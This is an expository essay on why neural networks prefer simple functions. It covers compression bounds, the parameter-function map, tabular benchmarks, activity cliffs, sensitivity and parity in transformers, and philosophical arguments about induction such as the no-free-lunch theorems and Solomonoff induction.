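With 95% probability, a 5,000-bit classifier trained on 50,000 examples has an error rate on new data at most 19 percentage points higher than on its training data. A classifier that had memorized random CIFAR-10 labels would need about 166,000 bits, and the same formula would then allow an increase of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. This gives a precise sense in which simplicity can explain generalization, or success on new data. The bound depends on the length of the classifier that training found, even if the network could have represented far longer ones.

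Goldblum and colleagues also tested a network designed for images on tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each record into a picture by assigning one pixel to each feature. Neighbouring pixels had no particular connection, but the network still did well, and the guarantee accounted for most of its accuracy. Simplicity must therefore help in tasks without the spatial structure of photographs. (The theorems according to which no learner beats another on average assume that all labellings are equally likely, which these results contradict.)

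Goldblum and colleagues call their limits "likely very loose" because their compression is probably far from the best possible. Low values are still good evidence of simplicity, as with Lempel-Ziv scores. But if one task's labels compress less than another's, the first task may be more complex, or the compressor may suit it less well.

The greater limitation for the dispute with Yao is that the classifier that compresses the labels may disagree with the target function on altered pictures. In Nakkiran's task with the tiny extra number, the fragile one-line rule compresses all the labels to almost nothing. Networks trained on photographs also use fragile features. Compression therefore shows that natural photographs have an accurate classifier with a fairly short description, but it doesn't show how long the description of a stable classifier has to be.

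### From weights to functions

Other evidence concerns the networks. A network's weights determine which function it computes, and many settings of the weights give the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. They asked which functions random weights produce.

One experiment used a small network that takes seven bits as input and returns one. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. In ten billion random draws, some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. The curve spans 39 orders of magnitude when extended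 to the rarest functions.

The researchers connect this to a theorem about maps from inputs to outputs, which suggests that the probability P of a function with complexity K obeys

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function. A function that needs a long description can come only from a small share of the possible weights.

To test whether this bias explains success on new data, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and most do no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. The researchers could also weaken the bias, because in networks with a certain type of unit, larger initial random weights make complex functions more likely.

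On simple target functions, the strongly biased network made few errors on new inputs, and the weakly biased one made considerably more. Errors rose with the target's complexity, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

Mingard and colleagues explain the results by counting the functions at each level of complexity. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles that number. In the strongly biased network, it also roughly halves the probability of each function, so no level of complexity dominates. In the weakly biased network, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so complex functions dominate. When the researchers discarded all functions above a complexity limit, the weakly biased network improved, but the strongly biased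 one hardly changed, as long as the limit was no lower than the target's complexity.

They found similar patterns on images. Networks with a weaker bias did worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on MNIST their disadvantage shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the labels with wrong ones. The images stayed the same, so the disadvantage shrank because of the labels. For images, though, the researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs near a decision boundary, so these experiments are more relevant to smoothness than to description length.

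Mingard and colleagues infer from this that the data on which networks succeed "cannot be too complex". The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the evidence shows that natural labellings fit the biases of networks, and Lempel-Ziv compression captures those biases only roughly. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect real target functions to be simple but don't measure their complexity, and they leave open which complexity measure best captures real-world regularities.

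Language models are also biased toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from i × (i + 2), and found that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their formulas got longer. Much of this bias may come from training. They also had versions of the smaller GPT-2 generate strings of 100 bits, and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each string when repeated. The average length was 98.36 for coin tosses, about 98.00 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained models. The untrained models' bias is statistically clear but tiny in this test, so the trained models' bias mostly reflects regularities in text.

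### Which features networks learn first

A simple target function doesn't ensure that a network learns it, because the data may contain an even simpler pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which pattern a network will use from the cost of describing N labels:

total cost = description of the model + N × average cost per label

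With few examples, the model makes up most of the total description length, so the pattern with the shortest description wins. A longer model that predicts better wins once there are enough examples for the bits it saves on labels to exceed its extra length. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while the intended pattern takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The intended pattern takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it wins once there are more than 10,000 examples. A third pattern that takes 12,100 bits and leaves 0.2 would overtake the intended one after 100,000.

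To test this, the researchers trained networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large ones. They gave the digits colours that partly matched the right answer. In other experiments they also added small watermarks, which matched the answer more closely but came in many different patterns. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. With watermarks present, they relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

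The researchers estimated each pattern's description length from how quickly a network learned it when trained on that pattern alone. "Simple" here therefore means quick to learn, and the high correlation doesn't show that networks favor short programs in general. Marty and colleagues add that real tasks have many partly useful features, and that networks may blend these features instead of switching between them.

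Even so, the experiments show why more data doesn't always lead a network towards the target function. The extra data first ruled out the colour shortcut and later made the watermarks worth learning. Shape was the reliable feature throughout because it determined the correct label, while colour and watermarks could change in a new setting. The experiments didn't involve adversarial perturbations.

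### How researchers chose the tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks on which machine learning already works. An image dataset becomes a standard benchmark only if networks can make progress on it, and researchers rarely publish data on which every method fails. If networks succeed only on simple tasks, the tasks in the literature will be simple even if many others are complex. Goldblum and colleagues concede that they can't be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

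People may also notice and define mainly tasks that suit them. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) says it is unclear why practical problems should be compositional. It conjectures that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure, and that our language and the problems we care about reflect it. Labelling photographs of animals fits this idea well, since the correct label is the one a person would give.

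However, human judgement can't explain every success, since networks also predict how proteins fold. Mingard and colleagues take success across many sciences as a sign that the networks' inductive biases match something in nature. But scientists chose those problems too, and nobody has a random sample of useful tasks.

This selection does little to help Yao, because Yao's claim is about useful models, and therefore about tasks on which learning succeeds. It matters more for predicting whether the next task will be simple. Code-breaking, for example, would be very useful, but cryptographers design ciphers so that no learner can find the pattern.

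## Tasks whose answers change abruptly

Small changes to a photograph rarely alter its correct label, but in some other tasks a small change to the input changes the correct answer. Changing the last digit of a number can turn it from even to odd, and deleting a minus sign turns a debt into a credit. An accurate model of such a task has to be sensitive to these changes. The best candidates for the kind of task Yao describes involve tables of records, molecules, language and computation.

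### Tables of records

For many years, the best models for tables such as loan applications or house sales were large collections of decision trees. Because a tree tests columns one by one, its answer is constant within blocks of the input space and jumps at their edges. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree models with neural networks on 45 tables, using about 400 settings of each model. On tables cut to 10,000 training rows, the tree models did better however much the networks were tuned.

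To find out whether the jumps were the reason, the researchers smoothed the training labels, using only each table's five most important columns. Each row's label became a weighted average of all the training labels:

new label of row i = Σⱼ K(i, j) × yⱼ / Σⱼ K(i, j), with K(i, j) = exp(−D²/2ℓ²)

Here D is the distance between rows i and j, and ℓ is a length the researchers varied. A row at a distance of 2ℓ gets a weight of about 0.14, while the row itself gets 1. This smoothing blurs any pattern finer than about ℓ in the training data and leaves the test labels unchanged. Even a small ℓ clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree models but barely affected the networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues conclude that the tables contain irregular patterns that help with prediction, and that the networks had not been learning them.

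One such pattern occurs in a table of 38,474 records from the Australian electricity market. Using the two most important columns, a collection of trees got 85% of test rows right and a network got 80%. The trees' answers switched back and forth along the date column, while the network's did not. But this pattern may not be part of the task. If the test rows are a random sample, each has training rows from nearly the same time, and a model can do well by memorizing what was happening then, which wouldn't help it predict next year. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tables, warns that random test samples overstate the accuracy of such models when the job is to predict the future.

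Another experiment by Grinsztajn and colleagues suggests that irregular patterns don't fully explain the trees' advantage. When they rotated the data at random, which mixes all the columns together, the networks beat the trees. Rotation preserves every distance between rows, so the target function is exactly as smooth or jagged as before. The trees' advantage therefore depends on testing columns separately, which helps when each column has its own meaning and many are irrelevant.

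### Fitting the activation function to the task

In 2025, Teney and colleagues tested whether networks do poorly on some tasks because they are biased toward functions that are too simple. They varied this bias by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. They replaced the usual ReLU or similar function with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, which could take almost any shape.

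The researchers found the curve using two nested training loops. The inner loop trained a network while the curve stayed fixed. The outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the network's error on examples held back from training, then started again with new random weights and a new split of the data. Because of these restarts, the curve had to work for many networks. They could then use it like any other activation function.

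They tried this on 16 of Grinsztajn and colleagues' tables. Ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best networks had a separate learned curve for each column, and sometimes beat the trees. Their outputs had sharp edges parallel to the columns, as a tree's do. On some tables, the most accurate networks had a high total variation, meaning that their output changed a lot from one example to another. On others, accuracy peaked at a low total variation, and ordinary networks did quite well.

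By 2026, networks had caught up with trees on most tables of moderate size. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that they match or surpass trees on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Many of the best are tabular foundation models, which train in advance on many tables. They then read a new table's labelled rows and predict its missing labels in a single pass. In *Beyond IID*, such models clearly beat all others on half of the 142 tables tested and matched the best rival on another 20%. Trees and conventional networks still led on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables whose test rows came from new groups, such as hospitals absent from the training data. *TabFM* (2026) presents a newer model that won most of its comparisons against each rival on a benchmark of 51 tables.

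How the data are presented to a model still matters. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), coding agents wrote a separate program for each table to clean the data, build new columns and process the predictions, without changing the TabFM model. This reduced TabFM's average shortfall relative to the best method on each table from 3.2% to between 1.3% and 1.9%. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026) instead stretches a column wherever the target changes quickly, so that the target changes more gradually. Tables have not become smoother since 2022, so much of the old gap must have come from how networks learned.

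Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions made little difference on four standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that many networks already use. The researchers conclude that standard activation functions are nearly optimal for classifying images, and suggest this is because the field developed them largely on such tasks.

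The result changed when a network had to output the class number as a single value instead of a separate score for each class. Learned activation functions then raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on SVHN and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The pictures and their classes were the same, so the extra difficulty came from how the answer was encoded. In CIFAR-10, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so a single output has to change by most of its range between two similar vehicles.

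Teney and colleagues also trained small networks on 22 algorithmic tasks, each combining two inputs by a fixed rule. One is addition modulo 27, where the total starts again from 0 after 26. The networks were trained on 80% of the possible pairs and tested on the rest. A learned activation function made training on modular addition about ten times faster. Across all 22 tasks, networks with ReLUs averaged 19.9% accuracy, and networks with a single activation function learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5%.

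The curves learned for modular addition looked like sine waves, which suits the task. If the numbers 0 to 26 are placed around a circle like the hours on a clock, adding a number means moving around the circle. The step from 26 to 0, which is a large jump on a number line, is then no larger than any other step.

None of these experiments measured robustness to adversarial examples. They show that some tasks benefit from functions with more ups and downs than an ordinary network tends to learn, but not that every accurate function for these tasks must be unstable.

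### Different image tasks

Chang and colleagues found that the best degree of simplicity varies even among image tasks. They gave a version of CLIP smoother units and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy on the standard test set and two newer ones rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the best setting was closer to the original setting. The researchers suspect those photographs require more attention to fine detail.

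However, smoother units made the network easier to fool. Under one standard attack on CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 41.2% with the original units and 26.6% with the smoother ones. In another version of CLIP, a change that made the function more complex raised accuracy under the same attack from 17.3% to 32.5%. This fits Nakkiran's examples, in which the robust classifier is the more complicated one.

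But the attacks may have been too weak to measure robustness well. One of them repeats a simpler attack in small steps, so it should be stronger. Yet the network with the original units kept 88% accuracy against the repeated attack and only 54% against the single-step attack, so the repeated attack must have missed many errors.

### Molecules

Medicinal chemists call two molecules an activity cliff if they are nearly identical but differ greatly in potency, often by a factor of 100 or more. Adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) can be enough if it stops the molecule from fitting the pocket of the protein it must bind to. A model that predicts potency from structure must give very different answers for the two. A molecule can't change by less than an atom, so a small change here means the smallest one possible, as with flipping a bit.

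The height of the cliff depends on the scale. Binding strength varies exponentially with energy, so the energy difference between two molecules is

ΔE = RT × ln(ratio of binding strengths)

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At body temperature, a ratio of 100 corresponds to about 2.8 kilocalories per mole, which one or two hydrogen bonds can account for. Part of the abruptness also comes from describing the molecule without the protein. In a three-dimensional model of both, the extra methyl group collides with the wall of the pocket, and the energy rises steeply but continuously as the atoms approach each other. Activity cliffs are therefore real obstacles for a model that sees only the drug's formula, but a richer description of the input could make them less abrupt.

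### Sentences

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured how easily changes of wording alter the correct label of a text. Their measure, block sensitivity, roughly counts the separate parts of a text that one could each rewrite to change the label:

block sensitivity = the largest possible sum of Var(label when only part P varies)

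The sum is over the parts P of the text, which is divided so that the total is as large as possible. The labels are +1 and −1, and the variance depends on how likely each rewriting is in context. A part contributes 1 if its likely replacements give each label half the time, and 0 if they never change the label. In a review that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, replacing one adjective rarely changes the label because the likely replacements are also positive.

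The researchers estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks, using one language model to suggest replacements and usually another, RoBERTa, to label the results. Block sensitivity was low, mostly below three, for judging whether a review is positive. The averages were highest for tasks designed to require reasoning, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies the conclusion that he worked at Apple. Using the models, the researchers found five separate parts that could each be changed to break the inference, for instance by replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the conclusion.

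To check whether the sensitivity came only from RoBERTa, people labeled samples from two of the tasks. With human labels, sensitivity on the inference task was somewhat lower but still clearly higher than on film reviews. This is good evidence that the correct answers are more sensitive on some language tasks than on others. But changing "Apple" to "Google" changes what the sentence means, so a model can be right to change its answer.

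High sensitivity was an obstacle mainly for simple models. Hahn and colleagues prove that a classifier that averages information from small groups of words has limited block sensitivity, however long the text is. Across the tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a classifier of this kind, −0.82 for a recurrent network without pretraining, and −0.05 for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a large amount of text. The researchers suggest that pretraining helps partly by turning sentences into a form from which a less sensitive function can extract the answer.

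### Why transformers struggle with parity

Parity is the extreme case, because every accurate function for it must be sensitive. Suppose a function gets the parity of *n* bits right on all but a share *e* of inputs. If we pick an input at random and flip a random bit, the function is right on both inputs with probability at least 1 − 2*e*. Whenever it is right on both, its answer changes, because flipping one bit always changes the parity. Its average sensitivity is therefore at least *n*(1 − 2*e*). On 11 bits, a function that is 90% accurate has an average sensitivity of at least 8.8.

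Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can represent parity but rarely learn it from strings and their answers alone. Hahn and Rofin explain this by proving that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs is easily disturbed. If its outputs are +1 and −1 and someone makes a tiny random change to all its weights, the average squared change in its output is at least about

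average sensitivity / n

for long inputs, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity this comes to about 1, which is the error of a model that always answers zero. For the majority function, average sensitivity grows only with the square root of *n*, so the limit falls to zero.

Weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to find them. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the effect of small weight changes grew steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for majority. In training runs on 25 bits, this effect rose sharply just as the error dropped to zero. Under the theorem, sensitivity to inputs implies sensitivity to weights, but Yao's argument about Fisher information requires the converse.

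The obstacle comes partly from the type of network. Hahn and Rofin note that older recurrent networks learn parity easily and apply it correctly to strings longer than those they were trained on. Their theorem applies to transformers that process a whole string at once, in the limit of very long inputs. It describes the possible weights, not the course of training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* reports that transformers with random weights almost always compute a function with some inputs of low sensitivity. Parity has no such inputs, so training almost never starts near it.

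### Abrupt answers from simple steps

A recurrent network reads one bit at a time and can keep track of the parity so far. A transformer can do the same if it writes out the running parity after each bit. It then has only four cases to learn, one for each combination of the running parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, and small weight changes had little effect even on strings of about 300 bits. Flipping any bit of the string still changes the final answer, but the network doesn't have to learn to get from the whole string to that answer in one step.

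Adding 1 instead of 0 to 999,999 changes every digit of the result, yet each step of column addition combines only two digits and a carry, so it has 200 possible inputs. A computer program can likewise produce very different outputs for similar inputs, even though each of its steps changes only a few stored values.

Working in steps requires each step to be highly reliable. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a calculation of 1,000 steps is error-free only 37% of the time. But writing down a digit removes any disturbance inside the network that is too small to change that digit, so these small disturbances don't build up.

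*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) calls more sensitive functions more complex because their answers depend on more of the input bits. This kind of complexity is different from description length. Parity, addition and the rules of a programming language all have short descriptions, and a learner that finds the steps can apply them to inputs of any length.

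Cryptographic functions can also have short descriptions, but their designers make them hard to learn. SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files, turns a file of almost any size into 256 bits, and flipping one bit of the file changes about half of them. Anyone who knows the steps can carry them out, and so could a model that had learned them. But no known method can learn to predict the output from examples of files and their fingerprints, because the intermediate results are hidden and the output looks random. By contrast, if the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of *n* bits, slightly more than *n* examples are usually enough to identify the subset by solving linear equations.

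### Which kinds of requirement these tasks support

| Domain | Do correct answers change abruptly? | Main obstacle for learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of records | On some tables, partly because of how the columns encode the data | Networks' learning methods, at least until recently |
| Molecules | At activity cliffs | Descriptions that leave out the protein |
| Reasoning about text | When a changed word alters the meaning | Models too simple for sensitive functions |
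| Parity, arithmetic, programs | Yes | Having to learn the whole computation in one step |
| Cryptographic functions | Yes | No affordable way to learn from examples |

Yao's claim that correct labels change abruptly is true of computation, activity cliffs and some language tasks. For parity, the stronger claim that no stable solution exists is also true, if "stable" means that flipping one input bit doesn't change the answer. The evidence from tabular data mostly supports the weaker conclusion that ordinary training used to miss good solutions. Image classification doesn't support the claim that labels change abruptly, since standard networks already suit it well.

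A model can avoid adversarial examples even when the correct label changes abruptly. A model of parity should change its answer when a bit flips, but it can round its inputs to remove smaller disturbances, as the robust classifiers in Nakkiran's tasks do. Pocket calculators, which are useful and reliable, do something similar with voltages.

Cryptographic functions are the closest example of tasks whose answers change abruptly and that a model can't learn. But no model has learned to compute them from examples, so they aren't evidence of what useful learned models must be like.

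## What justifies preferring simple functions

Many functions fit any set of examples but give different outputs for any input outside the set. A learner has to prefer some of them, and neural networks tend to prefer simple ones. This preference has worked well on photographs and many other kinds of data, but past success doesn't explain why it worked or show that it will work on the next task. David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies our belief that the patterns we have observed will continue.

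### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted before. There are eight possible histories. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. Every other rule has the same tally, including "predict the opposite of yesterday". Whatever a rule predicts, the prediction is wrong in half of the histories that began the same way, so on average every rule is wrong half the time.

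For classifiers with two labels, the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible labelling of the unseen inputs, counting each labelling equally. This is the same as deciding each unseen label by a fair coin toss, so no learner can beat guessing on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that averaging this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses an average over all target functions to show that a learner's performance depends on how well its preferences match the tasks it is given. A learner that beats guessing on some target functions must do worse than guessing on others. Wolpert doesn't claim that all target functions are equally likely in the real world.

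The loss can be tiny when averaged over all the other functions. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions from seven bits to one. Suppose a learner labels every unseen input correctly whenever the target is among the million simplest. By the theorem, its average accuracy on all the other functions must then fall below 50%, but only by about 10⁻³³. Preferring simple functions therefore barely reduces accuracy on a typical complex target, but it doesn't help there either. It helps only if targets in practice tend to be simple. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a strong simplicity bias helped most on simple targets.

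Even if real tasks are not spread evenly over all labellings, that alone doesn't justify preferring simple functions, because an uneven spread could just as well favour complex ones. Wolpert also averaged over all possible spreads and again found no difference between learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this makes the same unsupported assumption about spreads that was first made about labellings, and that Wolpert, not his critics, has to justify it. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no average. Under this theorem, every method that turns data into predictions fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Every method therefore needs an inductive bias, and no bias is right for every situation.

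The theorems apply even to cross-validation, in which researchers hold back some of their data and choose whichever method predicts it best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst. Over all possible targets, the two do equally well. Wolpert observes that scientists often argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or short programs, but never about whether to prefer methods that pass such tests.

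### Networks that fit their data perfectly

Statisticians used to explain why simplicity helps without assuming that the target function is simple. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training data along with the pattern, and then it does badly on new data. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error will typically generalize poorly. The remedy was to restrict the model so that it could fit the pattern but not the noise.

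Modern networks often do well without this restriction. They can have far more weights than training examples and fit every example exactly (interpolation), yet still predict new examples accurately. When this happens despite noisy data, researchers call it benign interpolation. The same networks can fit random labels, so an inability to fit noise can't explain their accuracy on new examples.

Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random. No classifier can then predict new labels with an error rate below 10%, but an interpolating network has a training error of zero. The gap between its training error and its error on new labels is therefore at least ten percentage points, however much data it sees. A theory that explains success by showing that this gap is small can't explain why an interpolating network succeeds.

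Making a model larger can even help after it has begun to fit noise. In a pattern called double descent, the model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model grows, which is the textbook result. Once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

According to Belkin, successful methods choose the function that is smoothest, by some measure, among those that fit the data perfectly. A larger model can represent more such functions, so its smoothest one may be smoother than a smaller model's. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Belkin calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor", the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

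Training can produce a smooth function even when its objective doesn't reward smoothness, as a small example shows. A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, such as 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them equally, so they end at 1 and 1. This solution has the smallest weights and the smallest Lipschitz constant of all, about 1.4 compared with 141 for the other pair. Mathematicians have proved that training favors such solutions in linear models, but a similar preference in deep networks is still a hypothesis.

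Smoothness in this sense doesn't guarantee robustness, because a function that fits every label must also fit the wrong ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Peter Bartlett and others on linear models and simplified networks, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. New photographs rarely land on a spike, so accuracy falls very little. But if a photograph of a panda is mislabeled in the training data, an interpolating network repeats the mistake, and an adversary could look for such errors.

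### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations like Belkin's use "simple" in a different sense from the older theory. In the older theory, simplicity is a property of the whole class of functions a learner chooses from. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of 1,000 classifiers, fixed in advance, and tests them on 10,000 examples. With 95% probability, every classifier's error rate on new data is within 2.3 percentage points of its error rate on the examples. The guarantee is this strong because, with a short list, there are few chances for a bad classifier to do well on the examples by luck.

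The guarantee depends on how many classifiers are on the list, not which ones, so a class can be simple even if every function in it is complex. All 1,000 classifiers could be random labellings, each with an enormous description, and the figure would still be 2.3 points.

Many classes are infinite, so the theory measures their capacity by the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in every way if the points aren't in a line, but they can't do this for any four points, so their capacity is three. The central theorem states that a class has a guarantee of this kind, whatever the source of the data, exactly when its capacity is finite. The guarantee requires no assumption that the world is simple, but it ensures only that the training error is a fair guide to the error on new data, and both may be high.

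A network that can fit random labels has too much capacity for a useful guarantee of success on new data. Newer explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the single function that training selects, which might have small weights, a smooth shape or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a single function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem connecting that simplicity to success on new data. Calling these properties "simplicity" presents an assumption about which functions are good as an established principle.

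One of their examples is the family of functions sin(αx), where α is the only adjustable number. If we count parameters, hardly any family could be simpler. But if the sign of the sine is the label, the family can label an unlimited number of suitably placed points in every possible way. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose their labels should be minus, plus and minus. Setting α to 1011π does this:

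sin(101.1π) < 0, sin(10.11π) > 0, sin(1.011π) < 0

The sine is negative when the whole number in front of π is odd and positive when it is even. Each digit of 1011 except the last therefore stores one label, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Labelling 50,000 points this way takes a number with up to 50,001 digits.

This example is a strong objection to counting parameters but a weaker one to the other measures. Storing 50,000 random labels in α takes about 50,000 bits, so the function is correctly classified as complex by its description length. It is also complex by its Lipschitz constant, which is already above 3,000 for three points. The objection to description length has to be that it depends on the choice of language, and the objection to smoothness that it depends on the choice of distance.

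### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is an attempt to make description length a universal guide to prediction. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it considers every program that could be producing the sequence and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As the bits arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to the others, and the next prediction is a weighted vote. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that this solves the problem of induction.

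If a program produces the sequence, the number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most about the program's length in bits. A 100-bit program, for example, starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, that program's share of the total weight at least doubles. The share cannot exceed one, so this can happen only about 100 times, however long the sequence is.

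Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this guarantee comes from giving every program some weight, not from favouring short programs. If the 100-bit program swapped weights with a 1,000-bit program, the limit on mistakes would rise from 100 to 1,000, but the method would still succeed eventually on every sequence that a program can produce. Infinitely many programs can't all have large weights, so any such method must favour some of them, but the mathematics doesn't determine which.

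Computers can only approximate Solomonoff's method, and no method that a computer can run has the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by running the predictor and always outputting the bit it considers less likely. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method in some suitably chosen language.

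### How much the choice of language matters

The standard defence of description length is the invariance theorem. If one language can run programs written in another with the help of a translator, then a function's description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every function. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes the usual conclusion that enough data will override any differences due to the choice of language.

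But the constant can be arbitrarily large. A random labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes about 166,000 bits to describe in an ordinary language. In a language with a built-in command that prints exactly this labelling, it takes only a few bits. The theorem still holds, because a translator into the ordinary language has to contain the 166,000 bits. That difference is negligible for a sequence of a billion bits, but here it determines whether the labelling counts as simple or complex. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes between two cases. If we fix two languages and then let a sequence grow, the difference per bit shrinks to zero, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like.

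Defenders can reply that nobody uses such a language. Ordinary programming languages have no commands for arbitrary labellings, and a short program in one of them usually stays fairly short in another. This makes large differences in description length meaningful, such as that between CIFAR-10's real labels and random ones, but not differences of a few hundred bits. The defence also relies on ordinary languages being suited to ordinary problems. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a preferred language "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". People designed these languages for the problems they wanted to solve, so a match would not be surprising, but the invariance theorem doesn't establish one.

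### What compression bounds explain

Defenders can also cite the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, which does seem to connect a single function's short description to its success on new data. The bound holds for every source of data and doesn't assume that the world is simple.

The proof counts descriptions, much as the guarantee for a list of 1,000 classifiers counts classifiers. There are at most 2ᴷ descriptions of K bits, so if K is small, few functions could fit the data by luck. The bound therefore works in any language, as long as the researchers choose it before they see the data. In the language with the built-in random labelling, the bound would also apply to that labelling, and would correctly imply that it is very unlikely to fit by accident.

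Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is useful only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the task. This is right for tasks that nobody has tried yet. For CIFAR-10, however, we don't have to assume it, because researchers have found a classifier that fits the data and has a short description. The bound then explains why that classifier works on new pictures from the same source. It doesn't explain why the task has such a classifier, or why much larger networks that nobody has compressed also work.

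Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem that shows how much a classifier's performance depends on the task. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can compress them by many more bits than its own description takes. Random labels for CIFAR-10 require 166,000 bits, and a 5,000-bit classifier could save only about 5,000 of them, or 3%. With random labels, a classifier of fixed size does no better than guessing once there are enough examples.

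### Simple laws, prepared data and local assumptions

One could justify the preference for simple functions by proposing that the world itself is simple. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen, 2022) defends a principle of this kind for physics. In the usual theory of electromagnetism, a field exists and obeys Maxwell's equations. A rival theory could deny that the field exists and instead write into the laws the exact value the usual theory gives it at every place and time. Every experiment would come out the same, but the rival's laws would be enormously complicated. Chen argues that we are right to reject the rival, and that doing so requires the principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. He accepts that nothing more fundamental justifies this principle.

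Chen claims that simpler propositions are more likely to be *laws*, and deliberately avoids claiming that they are more likely to be *true*. For example, Einstein's equation permits certain shapes of spacetime. A theory that permits all of those and a few random extra ones is more complicated, but it can't be less probable, because it is true whenever Einstein's equation is. Chen's principle is therefore hard to apply to classifiers, because the rule that separates pandas from wombats isn't a law of physics, and what matters is whether its answers are correct.

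Sterkenburg and colleagues find the claim that the world is simple hard to believe when stated so generally. They also object to inferring it from the success of machine learning, since the claim was meant to explain that success.

Another proposal is that simple patterns in a dataset come from the way people prepare it. Researchers decide which things to photograph, how to sort them and which pictures to discard, and these choices can make the patterns in the data simple. Researchers needn't put the patterns there by hand, because image classifiers find them from raw pixels. The proposal fits CIFAR-10 well, since its ten categories are everyday things that people can name at a glance. It fits internet text less well, since developers collect much of it with little preparation.

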